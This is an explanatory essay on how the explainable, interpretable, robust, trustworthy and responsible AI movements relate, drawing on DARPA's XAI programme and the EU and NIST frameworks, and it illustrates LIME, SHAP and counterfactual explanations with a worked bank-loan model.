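# Explainable, Interpretable, Trustworthy and Robust AI: How the Movements Relate and Why No Single Method Makes AI Responsible

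## What do the terms mean, and where did the movements come from?

Explainable AI, interpretable AI, robust AI, trustworthy AI and responsible AI are overlapping research movements that took shape in the 2010s, when banks, courts and armies were starting to rely on software that derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer. Researchers worried that nobody could follow how such software reached its results, that small changes in the input could disrupt its output, that it served some groups worse than others, and that no one in particular was accountable when it did harm. The movements began separately in computer vision, military research, journalism, law and corporate policy, and they came to use the same terms but did not always mean the same things by them.

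### A bank, a loan and five names

The software in question is a *model*, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the function fits a set of past cases, called the *training data*. Each property of a case that enters the function is a *feature*. For example, a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan can use records of earlier borrowers as training data. Each record contains three features (income, debt and number of missed payments) and a note of whether the borrower later defaulted, meaning failed to repay. The bank fits a model to these records and uses it to estimate the probability that a new applicant will default. The bank serves two groups of applicants, with default rates of 20% and 10%. Even if group membership is not a feature, the gap can still show up in the estimates, because people in the two groups may differ in income, debt and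 payment history.

In its simplest form the model could be a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability. With invented weights, and with income and debt in thousands, it might look like this:

z = −2 − 0.03 × income + 0.05 × debt + 0.8 × missed payments

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has missed two payments gets z = −0.6, which is a 35% risk of default. The risk would be 20% with one missed payment and 10% with none. If the bank refuses everyone above 25%, it will refuse this applicant. Real lenders have used models like this. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models by logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason.

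Now suppose the bank switches to a neural network, a model built from layers of simple units with thousands or millions of weights between them. It may predict defaults better, but it is a *black box* because nobody can tell why the applicant got 35%, even though the bank can inspect every weight. A simple formula can also be a black box to outsiders if the company that owns it keeps it secret.

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model itself works. A loan officer with a calculator can redo every step of the three-feature formula, but nobody can do that with the network. *Explainability* is the ability to give a person an account of why a system produced an output, as when the bank tells the refused applicant that two missed payments raised the estimated risk from 10% to 35%. *Robustness* is the ability to keep performing well when inputs or conditions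 change in a stated way. The bank's estimates should stay accurate if unemployment rises by two points, or if applicants arrange their finances to suit the formula. Lipton points out that borrowers can raise their credit scores this way by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

*Trustworthy AI* is AI with the properties that would justify relying on it, such as safety, fairness, privacy, robustness and transparency. The bank's model would have to predict well, treat both groups of applicants fairly and keep their records confidential. *Responsible AI* is the aim and practice of building, deploying and governing AI so that harm stays low and identifiable people answer for its effects. At the bank, a named manager would answer for wrongful refusals, and applicants would have somewhere to take complaints.

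Usage is looser than this. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "interpretability" to mean the ability to explain something to people or put it in words they can follow, which includes explainability. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. It also criticizes review papers for not distinguishing between explaining a black box and designing a model that people can understand. The bank faces that choice. It can keep the formula, or it can keep the network and add a separate tool that generates reasons for the network's outputs. These reasons are *post hoc explanations*, and someone has to check whether they match what the network computes.

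### Strange images and a courtroom score

Neural networks became impressive before anyone understood them well. In ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling pictures, the best program got 72% right in 2010 and 85% in 2012, when a deep neural network won. By 2015 the figure was 96%, just above the human average of 95%. These results are recounted in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of the field for the British research programme BRAID.

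In the middle of that run, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They searched for the smallest change that would flip the network's answer, and named the resulting pictures *adversarial examples*. The network labelled every picture in one set "ostrich". On handwritten digits, small tailored distortions reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable left it at 51%. Networks with a different design or different training data also failed on many of the same images, so the fault could not be an accident of one training run.

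The same paper also cast doubt on a way of interpreting networks, in which researchers assigned meanings to single units by collecting the images that made each unit respond most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues did this for random mixtures of units and got sets of images that looked just as coherent, which weakened the idea that each unit stands for a separate concept. They judged coherence by eye, which is weaker evidence than a measure of accuracy. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed networks' vulnerability to adversarial images to their largely linear behaviour. They also introduced a fast way to produce these images, giving robustness researchers a tool as well as a theory to debate.

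Journalism brought concerns about fairness to the wider public. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial program that gave courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The vendor contested this finding using a different measure of fairness. Tollon and Vallor list criminal sentencing among several scandals of the period, along with recruiting software, face recognition and voter profiling. Lipton, writing about risk scores of this kind, explained that a model's accuracy gives little assurance that it does not discriminate by race, so people concerned about fairness demand interpretability and ask to see how the model works.

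### DARPA's programme

The US military had a more practical reason for wanting explanations. An intelligence analyst who gets a recommendation from a big-data system has to decide whether to pass it on, and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle has to know when it is likely to fail. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and started work in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the goal as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, set out their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because its managers wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation.

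Early AI programs reasoned by explicit logical steps and could print those steps out, but Gunning and Aha observe that a summary of the inner workings did not satisfy users and that the programs proved too brittle for the real world. The learning systems that replaced them performed far better but did not explain their reasoning. DARPA's planners graphed this as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. They called the graph "notional," meaning that it was a sketch not based on measurements.

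They saw three ways to ease the trade-off. Teams could alter neural networks to learn more understandable features or to produce explanations along with their predictions. They could improve the kinds of model that people can already read. Or they could treat any model as a black box, feed it inputs, record the outputs and fit a simpler model that approximates it. For the bank, this would mean varying the income, debt and missed payments entered into the network and recording how its estimate changes. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The plan was for people to perform a task with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and also with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

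About 12,700 people took part over the four years, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for instance through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021), a set of slides by the programme's last manager, reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But the explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, they were more useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could reduce performance. A loan officer may well prefer a system that gives reasons, yet make no better decisions with it. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability was less rigid than the graph suggested. A Berkeley technique used explanation methods to check whether a network based its decision on the right parts of a picture, and it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9%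 on aircraft.

When the programme closed in 2021, its managers acknowledged what had not worked. The psychology team had set out to build a computational model of how explanation works but produced only a descriptive one. The programme had originally planned to give all the teams common test problems but used a range of different ones instead. The managers also concluded that there was no universal solution at the time, because different users need different explanations. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient or a review board. They suggested that future systems might fit the explanation to the listener automatically, but that was still well beyond the methods of the day.

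### What was "interpretable" supposed to mean?

The European Union added legal pressure in April 2016 by adopting the General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018 and restricts wholly automated decisions that significantly affect people. Many computer scientists read a "right to explanation" into it. Doshi-Velez and Kim understood the regulation to require algorithms that make such decisions to provide explanations, but some lawyers did not accept so firm a reading.

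Lipton asked what would satisfy such a right, and how anyone could show that an explanation was correct and not just soothing. Lipton argued that if people are to contest decisions, an explanation has to make claims that could turn out false, and there has to be a way to change the decision when they do. An applicant can use a bank statement to dispute "You missed two payments", but "Your overall profile did not meet our standards" contains no specific claim to dispute.

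Lipton's larger complaint was that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton argued that people ask for an interpretation when the score that training optimises leaves out something they care about. A hiring algorithm, for example, should respect ethics and the law as well as productivity, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a number. Transparency also has several meanings. It might mean that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, that each part makes sense separately, or that the training procedure is known to reach a unique solution. A linear model with thousands of features is too large for a person to work through, while a compact neural network may not be, so the bank's formula is readable mostly because it is short. Even a single weight can mislead, since the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or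 negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people often don't need an explanation. A badly chosen advertisement does little harm, and engineers have studied and tested aircraft collision avoidance so thoroughly that people rely on it without one. The need arises when the statement of the problem is *incomplete*, which they distinguish from uncertain. If a bank knows its estimates are off by five points either way, it can use statistics to deal with that uncertainty. If it wants a "fair" model but cannot list in advance every form unfairness might take, its problem is incomplete, and no margin of error will cover what it left out. An explanation then gives people a chance to notice the gap. The kind they need varies, since a refused applicant wants the reasons for one decision, while someone looking for bias wants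 the pattern across all of them.

They also asked for tests, the strongest of which has real experts do the real task using the explanation. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will output. The least demanding involves no people and measures a stand-in for understanding, such as how few features a model uses. A stand-in is of little use unless earlier human experiments have shown that it tracks understanding. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory went through more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI and found that methods advertised as explainable to humans had often not been tested on people.

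### Why companies chose "responsible"

The last of the five names, "Responsible AI", came from business. Tollon and Vallor date it to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms applied it to research meant to bring their products into line with social expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. European policymakers had already used the word "responsible" for technology, under the heading "responsible research and innovation". Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, PwC and Accenture drew up principles. By 2019 organisations had published more than 80 sets of guidelines, including one from an EU expert group, which preferred the word "trustworthy".

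Academics were writing about AI *ethics*, and the number of articles a year with both terms in the title rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020. Tollon and Vallor suggest why firms chose "responsible" instead. Calling work responsible praises it without committing a company to say what makes it good. Talking about ethics can lead to arguments about justice and about right and wrong, which companies may want to avoid. Ethics also seems to call for philosophers and political expertise, whereas responsibility can sound like following the right process with the right tools, such as checklists, impact assessments, fairness benchmarks and explainability kits.

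This is plausible, but it is an inference. Tollon and Vallor call it only one possible reason, they left interviews with practitioners to a second phase of the study, and they write for a programme that aims to bring the arts and humanities into the field. They also cite a count that gives firmer support for some scepticism about the label. Of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines, only half had taken any concrete step to put them into practice.

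Language models then changed both the concerns of responsible AI and the incentives behind it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, companies raced to sell systems that generate text, code and images. Tollon and Vallor see the commercial case for responsible AI weakening from that point, just as fabricated facts, deepfakes and copyright joined the list of concerns. Google had already dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its ethical AI team, in 2020, in part over a paper on the risks of such models. Microsoft and Meta later broke up teams of their own, though Microsoft kept an Office of Responsible AI, and in February 2025 Google scrapped its promise not to develop AI weapons. Governments pulled back as well. The same month, the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed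 unfair bias from its remit. By 2026 the typical concern is a language model that can carry out long tasks on its own. Its developers cannot trace its outputs by hand, just as the bank cannot trace its network's. The older questions still apply to banks, which continue to score loans.

### Silver bullets

Doshi-Velez and Kim described interpretability as a popular fallback for goals that nobody can fully measure, the idea being that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check that reasoning for safety, fairness and other qualities they care about. Software engineers have long called this kind of hoped-for solution a silver bullet. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that no single development in technology or management promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. The title compares software projects, which can seem innocent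 but end in missed schedules, blown budgets and flawed products, to the werewolves that silver bullets kill in folklore.

Brooks's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of work. *Essential* tasks involve working out the complex conceptual structure that makes up the software. For a bank's lending system, someone has to decide what counts as income and what happens when records conflict. *Accidental* tasks involve expressing that structure in a programming language and getting it to run on a machine. ("Accidental" here means incidental to the job.) Most of the big past gains had come from cutting accidental work, and Brooks thought so much of it had been cut that further progress now depended on the essential tasks. If accidental work takes up half of a project, eliminating all of it only doubles productivity. Brooks's claim concerned single developments within ten years, so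 it doesn't rule out progress through many smaller steps.

In AI, a silver bullet would be a single method that solves a problem in every setting. Responsible AI currently has none. This lack is accidental if it comes from the current tools, which may be unreliable or poorly tested, and research may end it by producing better ones. It is essential if it comes from the task itself. For example, the bank, the refused applicant and the regulator may need different things from the same model, or two things they all want may be impossible to have together when one group defaults at 20% and the other at 10%.

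A disappointing experiment shows that a particular method failed with particular people, and a later method may do better. A mathematical proof covers every method that meets its assumptions, including future ones, but a real bank may not meet those assumptions. DARPA's conclusion can be read as either temporary or permanent. Its managers wrote that there was "currently" no universal solution, which suggests that one might come later, but the reason they gave was that people differ in what they need explained, and better software will not remove those differences.

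## How are these movements related to one another and to responsible AI?

Whether a single method could make AI responsible depends partly on how the five terms relate. If they are synonyms, a bank that makes its loan model explainable has also made it trustworthy and responsible. If explainability and robustness are parts of trustworthy AI, the bank still has to work on the other parts. If all these properties are means to an end, the model could have all of them and the bank could still use it badly. Researchers and governments have used the terms in all three ways.

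### The terms as synonyms

Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, found that writers often use "responsible AI" interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". To find an agreed definition of responsible AI, they searched four research databases and narrowed the 10,313 results to 254 papers. Only five of these set out what makes AI responsible. All five name fairness, accountability and transparency, four add privacy and two add explainability. None lists robustness, though one includes "soundness", which Göllner and colleagues take to mean reliability or stability.

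The search itself partly explains why only five of the 254 papers defined "responsible AI". The query required a word beginning with "privacy" and another beginning with "ethic", "explain" or "trust", but it did not include "responsible". A paper on explaining diagnoses without exposing patients' records could qualify without using the phrase "responsible AI", and its authors would have had no reason to define it. The search may also have tilted the results toward privacy and away from robustness, because every paper had to mention privacy and the team excluded work on robotics, autonomous driving and cybersecurity, where robustness is a central concern. It covered only 2020 and 2021.

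In 2025, Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues attempted an umbrella review (a review of reviews) in *Unravelling Responsible AI*. They searched for systematic reviews published between 2013 and May 2024, and kept 12 of the 555 records that remained after removing duplicates. Five of the 12 did not define responsible AI, or responsibility in connection with AI, although their authors wrote as if readers would know what it meant.

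Across the 12, responsible AI was sometimes a synonym for ethical or trustworthy AI, sometimes a component of them, and sometimes an umbrella term covering both. The word "responsible" could refer to accountability for harm, a company's commitment to society, or the care users should take with a chatbot.

This search had the opposite limitation. It required a word beginning with "responsib", so it missed reviews of explainable, robust or trustworthy AI that didn't use one. It can show how people who write about responsibility see the other movements, but it reveals little about how robustness researchers see responsibility. It also returned papers about unrelated kinds of responsibility, which the team removed by hand. The team included only published reviews in English, which ruled out government guidelines, and the final 12 include reviews on dentistry, financial auditing and engineering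 education. That sample is too small and unusual to show how common each usage is. Still, two teams whose searches had nearly opposite limitations found the same confusion, and it matters in practice because a compliance officer who takes "responsible" to mean "explainable" may buy an explanation tool and do nothing more.

### Two official lists

Governments have mostly treated the terms as parts of a whole. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness here is social as well as technical, because AI can do harm even when everyone involved means well. The group described each component as "necessary but not sufficient", in a statement reproduced by the IT Law Wiki, so no single component makes AI trustworthy. For example,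 a bank's lending system can comply with every law and still treat people badly, or break down despite the bank's good intentions.

The components rest on four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability) and seven practical requirements. *Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2023) discusses each requirement in turn.

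The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The framework is voluntary guidance that describes a process for managing risk and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The two lists match up roughly as follows.

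| Concern | EU expert group's requirements | NIST's characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate entry |
| Working properly and withstanding trouble | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Openness and reasons | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent |
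| Equal treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry |
| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

Explainability appears at two levels in the EU scheme, as one of the four principles and as part of the transparency requirement. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues write that the principle requires decisions to be explainable only "to the extent possible" to the people they affect. If the bank could not say which factors produced a particular refusal, it might instead have to keep records that let someone trace the decision, open the system to auditors and be open about what the system can do. How much it would need to do depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. Robustness also appears twice, as one of the three components and,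 together with safety, as one of the seven requirements.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists explainability and interpretability together as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It distinguishes both from transparency, which concerns what happened in a system. Explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did and what the output means to the user. This meaning of "interpretability" is quite different from the ability to follow a model's workings. NIST doesn't list robustness separately, but discusses it with accuracy under "valid and reliable" and covers adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". NIST also treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. This makes sense for the bank, because a clear explanation of a badly wrong estimate does the applicant little good.

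The blank cells in the table partly reflect differences in labelling. NIST names human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability as core concepts of *responsible* AI, so it puts under that term some of what the EU calls "trustworthy". Officials on both sides have tried to align their vocabulary. The Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defines 65 terms, including "adversarial machine learning". The European definition of that term described an input designed to fool a model, while the American one described the practice of designing algorithms that resist attack. The joint definition covers both. The council set out the EU's three components and NIST's characteristics in the same paragraph but did not try to merge them.

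NIST's list may soon change. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026, so the 2023 list remains the reference. The entry on fairness and bias seems the most likely to be affected, though NIST has not yet shown what it will do with that entry. The agency has also been expanding the framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's main page, lists a companion document on generative AI from July 2024 and an April 2026 plan for another on critical infrastructure.

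The term "AI" in these names is now unsettled too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey pointed out the next day, in *AI by any other name?*, that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST promptly retitled its 2017 AI topic page *Super intelligence* but kept the framework's old name on it.

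### Properties as means to an end

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) argue that "responsible" and "trustworthy" should not be treated as synonyms. They describe trustworthy AI as the broad programme that includes technical requirements such as explainability, robustness and fairness, and responsible AI as the ethical and legal use of a system. They define a responsible AI system as one that ensures auditability and accountability throughout its design, development and use, in line with its specifications and the regulations of its field. Auditability means that outsiders can check the system, and accountability means that somebody is liable for the decisions that follow from its output.

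At the bank, engineers would first test the loan model under different economic conditions, measure how it treats the two groups of applicants and document the results. An auditor could then check those results against lending law, and the bank could defend a refusal or reverse it. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had already described responsible AI systems in 2023 as the result of putting trustworthy AI into practice through audits.

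Göllner and colleagues seem to put things the other way round, since they call trust an outcome of responsible AI. Much of the disagreement comes from their writing "trust/trustworthiness" as if the two were the same. Trustworthiness is a quality of the model and its makers, whereas trust is an attitude that people can hold for bad reasons. A friendly website might lead applicants to trust a terrible model. The properties that make a model trustworthy can help a bank act responsibly, and its responsible conduct can then earn people's trust.

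Accountability is harder to place because it is one of the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, while Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat it as central to responsible AI. Neither trustworthy AI nor responsible AI is therefore simply a part of the other. Treating a model's properties as means and responsible conduct as the end handles this better, because either can be present without the other. If the bank closes its complaints desk, its model remains as accurate, robust and explainable as before, but the bank is behaving less responsibly. Conversely, the bank would act responsibly by withdrawing a model it discovered to be unreliable, even though that model was not trustworthy.

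### Is explainability the foundation?

Many earlier writers counted explainability as one pillar of responsible AI. In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) argue that it is the foundation for all the pillars, which they list as fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety.

On this view, people can fix or defend a system only if they have some insight into it. The bank's engineers could look for unfairness by shuffling one feature among the applicants and measuring how much worse the network's predictions become. If shuffling postcodes makes them much worse, the network relies on postcodes, which may be a proxy for group membership. The engineers could look for fragility by plotting the estimated risk against debt. A sudden dip where the risk should rise would be a warning. A loan officer who knows the reasons for a refusal can better answer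 for it.

Baker and Xiang support their thesis with a survey of studies in which explanation methods helped with one pillar or another. Explanations can help people assess fairness, robustness and safety. For privacy, the claim is only that developers can combine explanation methods with privacy-preserving techniques without giving up the other requirements, which doesn't show that explainability is the foundation of privacy.

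A survey of successes also cannot show that the other pillars depend on explainability, and several of them can be achieved without it. The bank can compare refusal rates in its two groups without knowing why the network refused anyone. Szegedy and colleagues could show the fragility of image networks without explaining any individual answer. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a model or its outputs, typically by adding random noise. The limit holds whether or not anyone understands the model. People came to rely on the aircraft collision-avoidance systems that Doshi-Velez and Kim mention because those systems had been studied and tested.

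Explanations are most useful after a system has failed such a test, when engineers need to know what went wrong. Baker and Xiang also have a stronger case on accountability. The EU group's principle of fairness includes a right to contest decisions and seek redress, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues note that this calls for an identifiable decision-maker and an explainable process. Explainability is therefore nearly foundational to accountability and useful for several other pillars, provided that the explanations are accurate.

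### Fully explained and still wrong

A system can be unjust even if everyone understands it. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin made this point in *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire about a company that uses an algorithm to choose which elderly people to turn into nutritious slurry. They assess the scheme for fairness, accountability and transparency. They find that the algorithm selects some demographic groups more often than others, so they even out the rates. They also arrange for the people selected to learn the reasons and have a chance to object. The revised system does far better on all three criteria but still kills elderly people for food.

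The satire provides a counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that these properties guarantee justice, though it is not evidence of how real companies behave. Explanations often let people recognise an injustice and stop it, as supporters of explainability could reply. But in the story nobody is hiding anything, and nobody has both the power and the will to shut the scheme down.

The slurry machine would fail any decent list of requirements for responsible AI. It is hardly lawful in the EU group's sense, it violates the principle of preventing harm, and NIST would not call it safe. This is a good argument for long lists over single properties. But a less obviously harmful scheme could meet more of the requirements. The bank could use its three-feature formula to pick out the people most likely to default and sell them loans with punishing late fees. The formula would be as readable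 as before, and the bank could fully explain the score to every customer. Where such fees are legal, critics would have to object to the scheme's purpose, and explaining the score does not settle whether that purpose is acceptable.

The formula can also fail on safety while remaining clear. It puts the risk for the applicant with one missed payment at 20%, which is below the bank's limit, so the applicant gets the loan. Suppose a recession has raised everyone's real risk by as much as one extra missed payment would. This applicant's real risk is now 35%, but the formula still gives 20% because none of its three inputs has changed. The loan officer can explain exactly how the formula produced that figure, but it underestimates the borrower's risk, and the borrower may be taking on an unaffordable loan.

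### Can software be responsible?

Calling the improved slurry machine "responsible AI" sounds absurd, but some philosophers think the phrase is confused even when it describes a harmless system. In 2020 the philosopher Mark Ryan argued that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. We rely on a shelf to hold our books, but it does not betray us if it collapses. When we trust a friend, we assume that the friend has some goodwill towards us or recognises an obligation. On most philosophical accounts, this kind of trust requires motives that AI systems lack. Responsibility raises a similar problem, because we normally blame only moral agents, who can answer for what happened. On this view, calling software trustworthy or responsible is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy, although software can still be reliable.

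Critics of the labels worry that they will shift blame from people to software. A refused applicant who blames "the algorithm" may never ask who set the limit at 25%. Companies might also find it easier to make a product *seem* trustworthy, perhaps by giving a loan chatbot a warm human manner, than to behave in a trustworthy way themselves. The critics would call software "reliable", "safe" or "explainable" and keep the moral words for people. Some definitions give them grounds for complaint. Göllner and colleagues, for example, want the decision-making of responsible AI to be fair, unbiased and "with good intentions", but it is unclear whose intentions those are if the software makes the decision.

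The term "responsible AI" is usually taken to describe the people and institutions behind a system. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who wrote a book on responsible AI in 2019, listed several things the term can mean, including rules for governing AI, the role of its developers and efforts to include more people. None of these meanings makes the software the responsible party. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues summarise, likewise places ultimate responsibility for AI-based decisions on "AI actors", the people and organisations involved. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues trace the idea partly to responsible research and innovation, which asks researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, involve those it may affect and respond to what they learn.

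This reply works well for "responsible" but less well for "trustworthy". The Trade and Technology Council wrote that trustworthy AI concerns the processes and people in a system's life cycle as well as "the AI system itself", so the system is still supposed to be trustworthy. Defenders of the term can turn to a minority of philosophers who allow trust in objects. But those accounts tend to make reliability a condition of trustworthiness, and critics ask why policymakers don't just write "reliable". One reason is that a system can reliably leak personal data or refuse the wrong people, and "trustworthy" is a convenient word for all the properties that would rule this out.

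The reply also does little for people who see only the label and not the policy behind it. Whether the labels mislead these people is an empirical question, and the critics acknowledge that their concern is speculative. The philosophical question is not permanently settled either. Christian List argued in 2021 that if organisations can count as agents, AI systems could in principle do so too, but accepted that the systems of the time did not meet all the conditions for moral agency.

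## Is there a best method for explaining a model's decisions?

If the bank keeps its neural network, it can choose from many post hoc explanation methods. Three popular ones are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. LIME and SHAP are forms of *feature attribution*, which scores each feature's contribution to an output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. All three are *local*, meaning they explain one decision rather than the whole model. None is best for every purpose. Some of their differences come from flaws that better tools could fix, but others would remain because the methods are designed to answer different questions.

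Suppose the network gives an applicant with a large debt and several missed payments a 40% risk of default. To see what each feature contributes, the bank's engineers can withhold one or both. The network needs a value for every feature, so they substitute values from other applicants and average the resulting estimates. The average estimate is 10% with both features withheld, 20% with only debt included and 25% with only missed payments included. Debt adds 10 points by itself and missed payments add 15, but together they add 30. An attribution method has to choose how to divide the extra 5 points between them.

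### LIME: a simple model of one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME treats the model as a black box, so it works with any kind of model. It creates altered versions of an application by switching features off at random, and runs each version through the network. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, which a person can read.

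If f is the network and g is a candidate for the simple model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L measures how badly g imitates the network around the real application x:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered versions z. D is the distance between z and x, and σ controls how quickly a version's weight falls as that distance grows.

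With two features there are only four versions. Let the real application have a weight of 1, each version with one feature off a weight of 1/4, and the version with both off a weight of 1/16. The best fit, with each feature set to 1 if counted and 0 if not, is

estimated risk = 6.8 + 14 × debt + 19 × missed payments

So LIME gives debt 14 points and missed payments 19. The total is 39.8%, slightly below the network's 40%, because no weighted sum can match all four estimates. Changing only the neighbourhood, by giving all four versions equal weight, would change the scores to 12.5 and 17.5.

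LIME can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% right on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computes, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME's weighted sum may not be faithful if the model is highly irregular even close to the case in question. They suggested estimating faithfulness from the altered versions of the case and showing the estimate to the user.

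### SHAP: dividing the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In the loan example, the features are the team, and the 30 percentage points between 10% and 40% are the winnings.

The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. If debt comes first, it adds 10 points and missed payments then add 20. If missed payments come first, they add 15 and debt then adds 15. On average, debt contributes 12.5 points and missed payments 17.5. For n features, the score of feature i is

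φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, where |S| is the number of features in the group and v(S) is the estimate when only those features count. With two features, each fraction is 1/2. The number of groups doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so software usually approximates the result.

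Lundberg and Lee built on older results in game theory to show that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores must add up to the gap between the model's output and its starting value. A missing feature must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score must not fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three properties, as the total of 39.8% shows. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's procedure produce Shapley values. These weights force the simple model to match the network exactly when all the features count and when none do, here at 40% and 10%.

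The scores are unique only once someone has decided what "not counted" means, so this uniqueness doesn't prove that SHAP is the best method. Suppose the engineers fill the gaps only with values from applicants who have missed payments. The starting estimate is now 25%, and counting missed payments changes nothing because everyone in the reference group has them. Debt gets 15 points and missed payments get 0. Both sets of scores are correct. The earlier scores of 12.5 and 17.5 explain why this applicant is riskier than applicants in general, and the new ones explain why the applicant is riskier than other people with missed payments. A manager who saw only the 0 might wrongly conclude that missed payments don't matter to the network.

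Users of SHAP must also choose how to fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with values typical of people who share the applicant's other features, but a common shortcut treats the features as independent and takes values from anyone in the reference group. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, citing earlier work, that using typical values can give a large score to a feature the network ignores. For example, income might get credit because it helps predict debt. The shortcut avoids this problem, but it can run the network on combinations of values that are rare in reality, such as a huge debt and almost no income.

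### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that would help

A counterfactual explanation is usually the closest application that would have had the opposite outcome. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, credit the idea to work from 2017 by Wachter and others, and write it as a search for the change v that

minimises ‖v‖, subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

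where ‖v‖ is the size of the change. The bank's three-feature formula makes this easy to work out for the refused applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt of 20,000 and two missed payments. If only one feature changes, the bank would accept the applicant with a debt of 10,000, an income of 57,000 or one missed payment.

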